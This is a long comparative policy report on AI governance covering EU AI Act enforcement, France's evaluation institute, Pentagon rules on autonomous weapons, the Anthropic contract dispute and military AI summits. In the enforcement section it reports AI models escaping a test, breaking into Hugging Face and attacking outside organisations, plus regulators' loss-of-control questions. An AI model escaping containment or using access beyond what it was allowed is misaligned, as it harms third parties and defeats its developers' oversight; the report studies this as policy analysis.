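India added some threat language to its guidelines but steered the international discussion away from threats. Its AI Impact Summit of February 2026 had the themes of people, planet and progress. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) contrasts the summit with the Bletchley summit, which focused on existential risk. That month, the government's Press Information Bureau listed the safety institute and the two policy bodies among the country's achievements in AI, along with supercomputers, training places and start-ups.

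## How did the European Union and France join market rules to security bodies?

Officials at the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from the developer of a frontier model, test the model themselves and fine the company. British and American testers can do none of this without the developer's consent. Yet the EU officials work in the Commission's digital markets department. France put its own evaluation institute partly under the prime minister's defence and security staff and gave it no powers over companies.

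### Growth and rights in the plans of 2018

France published its AI strategy in March 2018, and the European Commission followed on April 25, as Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* notes. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) has three aims: to build up industry and spread the use of AI, to prepare people for changes in work and society, and to provide an ethical and legal framework in line with the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights.

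Much of the text is about investment. In 2016 private investors put between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion into AI in Europe, against at least €12.1 billion in North America. The Commission wanted at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020 and more than that every year for the following decade. It warned that Europe could otherwise lose its experts and become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere". These are mostly economic harms, though a strict coder might classify dependence on foreign suppliers as strategic competition.

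The Commission also defended rights partly on commercial grounds, writing that Europe's approach to technology, including its new data protection law, "creates a competitive edge". In December it agreed a plan with member states. The European Commission's *Coordinated plan on artificial intelligence* (2018) lists trust as one of four areas for joint work, along with investment, data and talent. An announcement reprinted by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, explains that people need to trust AI before they will accept and use it.

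Singapore's ministers reasoned in much the same way. In Europe, however, these rights are also binding law. The EU's top court can strike down EU legislation that violates the Charter, so the Commission could not have dropped the rights even if they had hurt sales.

Under the coding rule, the 2018 plan is mixed. One of its three aims is clearly economic and another is about rights, so the result depends on whether a coder treats retraining workers as economic or social policy. The plan frames AI as a threat only in a few remarks about cybersecurity.

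### Why safety became product law

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The treaties leave national security to the member states but let the EU write common rules for goods and services sold across the single market. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, rests mainly on this market power and excludes military and national security uses.

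As a result, the Act treats a risky AI system much as older EU laws treat a lift or a toy. For example, it classes software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. The developer must manage the software's risks, check the training data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee it. The developer then assesses whether the software meets these requirements, attaches the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and registers the product before selling it. If the software proves dangerous, officials can order it off the market.

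General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no particular use to assess, and the 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for them. After ChatGPT's release, members of the European Parliament pressed to add some. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, partly to protect young European developers such as France's Mistral. A month later, the negotiators agreed on binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm.

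### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 inside its digital department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Under the Act, officials presume that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Meta used almost four times that many to train Llama 3.1, which still falls below South Korea's higher threshold. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

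Developers of such models must notify the AI Office without delay, according to EUbusiness. They must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. All but the last are risks that a British security official might also list.

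These duties began to apply in August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could do little about a company that ignored them. In March 2026 an official complained that the larger developers were hesitant to share information, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported. The office's full powers took effect on August 2, 2026. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) matches them to articles of the Act, and they form a rough ladder:

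1. Officials request documents and information (Article 91).
2. They evaluate the model themselves, and can demand access to it (Article 92).
3. They tell the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
4. They impose a fine (Article 101).

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

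The AI Office has few staff to carry out these steps. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit when the office's enforcement powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Contractors will probably do some of the testing, since the European Commission has put out a tender for technical help that includes evaluating AI agents.

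### The first four months of enforcement

The powers came at an awkward time for the developers. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had found that one of its models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

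The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In an interview reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said officials wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor models after release. The same office also enforces ordinary market rules, and it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

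In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. On October 9, the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

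Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. In November it asked for more. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

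According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by early December and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not yet fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers.

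A case could fail on a point of market law, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round this by treating the escapes as evidence that the companies had assessed their risks badly, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act reaches that far. The exemption makes sense for a product like a toy, which cannot hurt customers if it never leaves the workshop. But an AI agent with an internet connection can do damage before it goes on sale, and a law written from the start as a security measure would probably have covered laboratory testing.

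An open letter summarised by Uuk raises a more practical weakness, which is that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

### Which duties did the turn to competitiveness delay?

Meanwhile, the Commission's language about AI had shifted towards growth. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission the report it had requested on European competitiveness. He estimated that Europe needed up to €800 billion of extra investment a year, and he counted the AI Act among the rules that burden its technology companies. The report also uses strategic-competition framing, because it treats dependence on foreign technology as a security problem.

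The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed in April 2025. It promised public computing centres called AI factories, up to five much larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and an effort to simplify the rules. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy* that October, the commissioner added competitions to develop European frontier models and a help desk for companies trying to comply with the Act.

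In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026, days before some of the duties it postponed were due to take effect.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring and lending | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
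| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's powers over developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The order of events supports the view that economic framing led to the delay. Draghi's report came 14 months before the proposal to delay the rules, and the Commission had announced in a growth plan that it wanted to simplify them. But preparations were also late, so even a government that cared only about rights might have postponed the same duties. Companies were still waiting for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the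 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement.

The EU delayed most of the protection for job applicants, borrowers and schoolchildren, while the rules on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control went ahead on time. The turn to growth therefore weakened the rights frame of 2018 more than it weakened the parts of the Act that resemble security policy, perhaps because only a handful of companies train systemic-risk models. Most of them are American, so sparing them would have done little for European industry. The new ban on sexual images is an exception to this pattern, but it burdens few legitimate businesses.

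Threat framing became prominent only after the AI Office's powers were in the law. In July 2026, Virkkunen warned in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced AI can produce cyberattack tools in minutes or hours, and that these tools could endanger infrastructure and society. Negotiators had agreed on the office's powers two and a half years earlier. Her warnings may explain why the first questions to developers were about security, although the summer's break-ins would have been reason enough.

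### France's institute between two ministries

France's 2018 plan grew out of a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. He proposed concentrating on four sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. None of the plans that Denford and colleagues studied named defence among the industries to support, so France's choice was unusual if Villani's report counts as part of its plan. President Emmanuel Macron promised €1.5 billion over five years, much of it for research.

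Villani worried about dependence on American and Chinese companies, but also about jobs, inequality and computing's energy use. His report is mixed by the harm test. It has more about strategic competition than the Commission's plan does, and very little about models that might be dangerous in themselves. When he wrote about defence, he mostly meant that the armed forces should use AI. France later created a separate defence agency for that task.

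The government announced the evaluation body almost seven years later, on January 31, 2025, ten days before the AI summit in Paris. It is called the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence, or INESIA, from its French initials. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers it together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise.

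INESIA is a federation of four existing organisations. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency and belongs to the security secretariat. Inria is the national research institute for computer science. LNE is a public laboratory that tests and certifies products, from medical devices to measuring instruments, and PEReN is a team of data scientists who help French regulators investigate online platforms. The government created no new legal entity, so the members supply the staff and cover the cost from their own budgets. This makes INESIA difficult to compare with the British institute, which has its own money. It is closer to India's network, except that INESIA's members are all part of the state.

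| | EU AI Office | INESIA |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Since 2024 | Since January 2025 |
| Department | Commission's digital department | Prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to rights | Risks to national security, unreliable models |
| Powers | Information, access, corrective measures, recall and fines | None |
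| Publications | Guidelines, codes of practice, templates | Joint tests, work on methods, a roadmap |

INESIA's tasks are to analyse risks to national security, support regulators and assess how well models perform. Its output has so far been mostly preparatory. It took part in the international network's joint tests, including those in French, and set out its programme for 2026 and 2027 in a roadmap.

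France is weaker evidence that framing matters than it first appears. Its government had named defence as a priority and placed its institute under a security body, the parent of ANSSI. But ANSSI already had people who could attack and test software, and its parent was the obvious place from which to coordinate them. The government also presented the institute alongside a summit devoted largely to investment and adoption, and the economy ministry has an equal part in steering the institute.

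EU law explains INESIA's lack of enforcement powers better than any French plan does. The Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, so the French parliament had little room to give INESIA the same powers. The treaties also keep the Commission out of national security, including the secret intelligence that a French official might use to judge whether a model could help an attacker. The French security secretariat has that intelligence but must rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily, because only the AI Office, which lacks the intelligence, can compel them to answer.

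### Has security taken over EU digital policy?

The political scientist Daniel Mügge argues in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) that the EU has come to treat digital regulation at least partly as a security matter. He says worries about rivalry between states have entered a policy area that the EU used to defend mainly in terms of markets and rights. The systemic-risk rules, which negotiators agreed after he wrote, seem to support his argument, since a market regulator now asks companies about weapons and loss of control.

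Guo and Zhang's explanation from institutional habit can serve as a reply, though they were addressing a wider question. The AI Office's powers fit their account well, since requests for information, orders to withdraw a product and fines based on turnover are all standard tools of European market regulation. The Act's fine of 3 percent of turnover is modest beside the 10 percent that the Commission can impose on a cartel. These powers are therefore not the exceptional measures that securitization in its original sense requires.

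Both accounts can be right about different parts of the Act. Security concerns helped determine which risks the AI Office examines, but its powers to address them come from the EU's authority over the market. Mügge's argument is stronger for chips, raw materials and cloud computing, where the Commission openly names dependence on rivals as the danger. It is weaker for the AI Act, which applies the same duties to Mistral as to OpenAI.

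## Does the framing of a national plan predict a country's military AI rules?

The Pentagon adopted its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, almost four years before any government published a national AI plan, so no plan can have caused it. In most other countries the military rules came after the plans. But defence ministries wrote those rules, while ministries for industry, science or digital affairs wrote most of the plans, and there is no obvious reason why the rules should follow from the plans.

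### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the policy as Directive 3000.09, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). American forces already had weapons that could pick their own targets, such as Patriot air-defence batteries. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

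The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims partly to make failures less likely and less harmful. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive allows such weapons as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and nobody has to approve each shot.

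A new weapon goes through roughly these steps:

1. The team developing it works out whether it is autonomous and whether an exemption applies. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen are exempt from senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles.
2. Before formal development, three senior officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, that there is a testing plan and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
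3. Engineers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to interfere.
4. Before the weapon goes into service, senior officials review it again. It must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
5. If the system later changes, for instance because its software has learned from new data, engineers test it again.

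A drone that searches for enemy radars and attacks them without human approval would need both senior reviews, but it would need neither if a soldier first picked the radar on a screen. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The 2023 revision made the process clearer rather than stricter. Breaking Defense reports that it lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but no major new limits. It also brought in the Pentagon's ethical principles of February 2020, which say military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" is the most concrete of these because it means people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

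President Trump's first administration adopted those principles a year after he tied AI leadership to national security. Framing AI as strategic competition was evidently compatible with new limits on military AI at that time.

### Looser rules in 2026

Trump's second administration used a stronger form of the same framing but adopted a different policy. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department that included a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

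On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that he gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year to keep up with AI. He also repealed Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Agencies were to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that repeatedly acted against the new policies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

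The 90 days ended on September 3, apparently without a published replacement, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy. Analysts disagree about how much of it needs to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions because people use terms like "semi-autonomous" and "agentic" interchangeably. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants a definition broad enough to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

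The choice of definition matters for systems that only recommend targets. If software proposes 500 targets in a day and an officer approves each one after a few seconds, the weapons are not autonomous under the 2023 definition, because a person has chosen every target. The senior reviews therefore do not apply, though they might under the broader definition.

Meanwhile the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth top-level command (Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo set deadlines for establishing it two months later (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

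### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to a conflict with Anthropic, one of the military's suppliers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the military used its models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

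In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable but no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave it three days to agree.

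If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either label it a supply chain risk, a label used to exclude companies that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

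Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely in the company's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticism and had little evidence that the company would sabotage its models. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, although the Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers.

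A month later, on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The ruling keeps Anthropic out of the military contracts that the second law covers. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

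The lawsuits are about retaliation and procurement, so neither ruling settles whether a machine may decide to kill someone. But the dispute does show that "lawful" use can include autonomous weapons, because American law has no general ban on them and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The contract was therefore the firmest limit on using Claude in such weapons, and the government would not accept that limit.

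The case also fits poorly with the prediction that a government focused on strategic competition will spare its own developers, since the US government tried to cut a leading American developer off from its customers. It was more concerned with keeping control over how the armed forces use AI than with protecting the developer.

### Britain, France and Japan

Britain published a growth-focused national plan in September 2021 and a separate *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* nine months later. The Ministry of Defence wanted to make the armed forces "AI ready" and warned that adversaries would use AI with less restraint. Alongside the strategy, it issued five ethical principles and ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

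In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into instructions for staff, in a directive called JSP 936. Each main defence organisation must put a senior officer in charge of responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical and safety risks from design to retirement and refer riskier projects to more senior people for approval. The directive covers office software as well as weapons, so it is broader than the American one. The only sign of it in the 2021 growth plan is a short passage on working with defence officials.

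France set its main limit on military AI in 2019, when the defence minister, Florence Parly, said the country would not leave decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders stay in control. The government created its defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024, with about €300 million a year to develop AI for the armed forces. The agency's purpose is to get systems into use, so it is evidence of French ambition in military AI but only weak evidence about French rules.

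In July 2024 Japan issued a policy on where its forces should use AI, such as in detecting targets, analysing intelligence and supplying units. In June 2025 the defence ministry added guidelines for research and development. Officials classify planned equipment as high or low risk, depending on how much AI influences its destructive functions. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. A project cannot proceed if it would break international law or produce a lethal weapon that works without human involvement.

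Japan's military AI guidelines are in some ways stricter than its civilian AI law, because a defence contractor that fails the review cannot carry out the project, while the civilian law has no penalties. The two texts appeared within a few weeks of each other and follow the same growth-focused national plans.

### China, India and South Korea

China has published its views on military AI mainly in diplomatic papers. A December 2021 position paper called on governments to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. A 2022 paper distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. A weapon would be unacceptable only if it was lethal, acted without human intervention throughout, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations.

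Few armies would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that kills without human approval but has an off switch would not meet the definition. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up much. The Chinese armed forces may well have stricter internal rules, but they have published nothing comparable to the American directive.

In 2019, a year after its national strategy, India created a Defence AI Council and a project agency to help the forces acquire AI. In October 2024 the military launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI, which its research organisation had developed around principles such as reliability, safety and transparency. The framework is closer to a testing method than to a set of limits on weapons, since it would help an officer find out whether a system works but not whether the armed forces should use it.

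South Korea has published more about using AI than about restricting it. Its 2023 defence reform plan emphasises AI and the combined use of crewed and uncrewed systems, partly because the number of young men available for military service is falling. The government is much more active on international rules and helped start the summits on military AI. Singapore and Canada, which also have growth-focused plans, have shorter statements. Singapore's defence ministry said in 2021 that its AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust, and Canada promised in its 2017 defence policy to keep appropriate human involvement in the use of lethal force.

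| Country | Framing of civilian plan | Main published military text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Economic and public benefit in 2016; mixed, with much strategic competition, in 2025 | Directive of 2012, revised 2023 | Binds the department; can be waived |
| Britain | Economic | Strategy of 2022, directive of 2024 | Binds the ministry |
| France | Mixed | Ministerial policy of 2019, ethics opinion of 2021 | Political commitment and advice |
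| China | Mixed | Position papers of 2021 and 2022 | Diplomatic positions |
| Japan | Economic | Guidelines of 2025 | Govern defence research and development |
| South Korea | Economic | Defence reform plan of 2023 | Mostly about acquiring systems |
| India | Economic and public services | Evaluation framework of 2024 | Guides testing |
| Singapore | Economic and public services | Principles of 2021 | Guides the defence ministry |
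| Canada | Economic | Defence policy of 2017 | Political commitment |

### Why civilian laws leave defence out

Most general AI laws do not cover military AI, so they do not fill any gaps in these texts. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts AI that is "developed and used only" for defence or national security, and leaves the details to a presidential decree. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope".

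Legislators had different reasons for leaving military AI out of civilian rules. The EU lacks authority over national security. Other governments have been reluctant to let civilian inspectors see secret systems, and armed forces are already subject to separate laws on targeting and weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order also left most military uses to a later memorandum.

The European exclusion is narrower than it looks because of the word "exclusively". If an army's target-recognition software later helps the police identify suspects, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model to banks and hospitals keeps its duties for the model when a defence ministry also becomes a customer, but those duties do not cover what soldiers do with it.

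Japan's milder law needed no such exclusion. In all these places, legislators left military AI to the defence ministry, whether their civilian law was strict or mild.

### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing states agree to have lawyers review military AI, put senior officials in charge of its most consequential uses, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off. An early draft called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out.

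The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The summits took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. None of the resulting texts is legally binding.

| Endorsed by | US-led declaration, 2023 | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
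| Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | No | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All states | Nearly 60 | More than 50 | More than 60 | 45 |

The 2026 figure comes from the list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). That list grew after the summit, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. They also agreed to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". RSIS (2026), a school of international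 studies in Singapore, points out that this was the first summit text that neither the United States nor China supported, and doubts whether there will be another summit.

Countries with growth-focused plans usually endorsed the four texts in this table. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada signed all four, while the United States and China, whose plans contain the most strategic-competition framing, did not. India and France are exceptions. India has a growth plan but endorsed none of the texts, and France signed all four even though its plan contains a good deal of strategic-competition framing. Alliances fit the table better than framing does, because until 2026 the American allies signed what the United States signed.

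The United States voted for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against another, as did Russia. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved that resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The turn to strategic competition and the arrival of a new administration sceptical of international rules in general both happened in 2025, so the votes are not enough to separate their effects.

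### The weapons convention in November 2026

Talks on a binding agreement about autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Diplomats had worked for years on what an agreement might contain, and a review conference in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, was their chance to begin formal negotiations (Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*).

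Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference overran into Saturday morning and ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both Russia and the United States.

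The compromise keeps the talks going and lets a government say it supports rules while it waits for others to agree on them. It also lets any member delay a binding text again at a later meeting.

### Do countries write more rules because they field more weapons?

If security framing leads governments to buy more AI weapons, and more weapons create more need for rules, countries whose plans emphasize security should have the most complete military AI rules. The United States is the best example. It had the weapons, the accidents and the money before anyone wrote a national AI plan, and it produced the earliest and most detailed process for approving autonomous weapons.

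China is the best counterexample. It has one of the world's largest armed forces and a national plan that called for military AI, yet its public record consists of papers for diplomats. Secrecy may partly explain this. Japan is the opposite kind of counterexample, because its ministry wrote a review process for weapons that were still in research. Britain has far fewer weapons than China and its plan was about growth, but it has published much more detailed instructions.

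Only the American, Chinese and French plans contain much strategic-competition framing, so the comparison is between three countries and six, which is too few to show a trend. The three also differ from one another. A military with many autonomous weapons has more need of rules, but the American changes of 2026 suggest that it may also resist them, because it has more programmes that rules could slow down. Hegseth rejected a supplier's limits in the same year that he planned a new command for autonomous weapons.

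### Do growth plans leave a gap?

Governments that treat AI as an economic matter mostly leave its military uses out of their civilian plans, but they do not necessarily overlook them. The defence ministries of Britain, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada have all published something on the subject, which is a good reason not to treat its absence from a civilian plan as evidence that a country has no rules.

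South Korea comes closest to having a real gap between its civilian and military AI rules. Its parliament passed a civilian law with compulsory duties but exempted defence, and the country has published no military equivalent of the American or British directive. But the growth framing of its national plan is a weak explanation. A heavily armed neighbour and a shortage of recruits give South Korea reasons to avoid committing to limits on military AI, and it has promoted international principles more actively than most countries.

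However a national plan is framed, a defence ministry that breaks its own AI directive mostly answers to itself, whereas a bank in the EU that breaks the AI Act can face an outside regulator.

### Having rules and being bound by them

The United States has the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons, but officials can waive the senior reviews, and a new secretary can replace the directive without a vote in Congress. Soldiers can be disciplined for ignoring it, while the department's leaders have much more freedom. The British directive has the same weakness, and the summit declarations are weaker still, since a government can stop following them without breaking any law.

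Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions legally requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon before adopting it. The treaty binds Britain, France, China, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The United States, India and Singapore never ratified it, although the American military reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The framing of AI plans does not explain this division, because the treaty is decades older than the plans. Article 36 also does not specify how much human control over a weapon is enough.

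Some members of Congress want to put part of the American policy into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). If such a provision became law, a defence secretary could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting the directive. It would also narrow what "any lawful use" allows in the Pentagon's contracts, since uses Congress had forbidden would no longer be lawful.

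## What besides framing could explain why these institutions differ?

All ten governments founded or announced an evaluation body between November 2023 and February 2025. The table lists these bodies in order of founding, with the framing of the plan in force at that time and the five features as they stood in late 2026.

| | Plan's framing | Existence | Department | Risks covered | Powers | Publications |
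|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Economic | November 2023 | Science, Innovation and Technology | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime, loss of control | None | Model tests, research |
| United States | Mixed | November 2023 | Commerce | Cyberattacks, weapons, flaws in rivals' models | None | Tests of Chinese models, guidelines |
| Japan | Economic | February 2024 | Economy, Trade and Industry | False or harmful output, bias, privacy, misuse | None | Testing guides |
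| Singapore | Economic and public services | May 2024 | University centre, with the digital industry agency | Data leaks, fraud, unsafe agents | None | Joint tests, methods |
| EU | Mixed (economic and rights) | 2024 | Commission's digital department | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, threats to rights | Documents, access, recall, fines | Guidelines, codes of practice |
| South Korea | Economic | November 2024 | Science and ICT | Technical faults, misuse, loss of control | None; its ministry can inspect companies | Research, methods |
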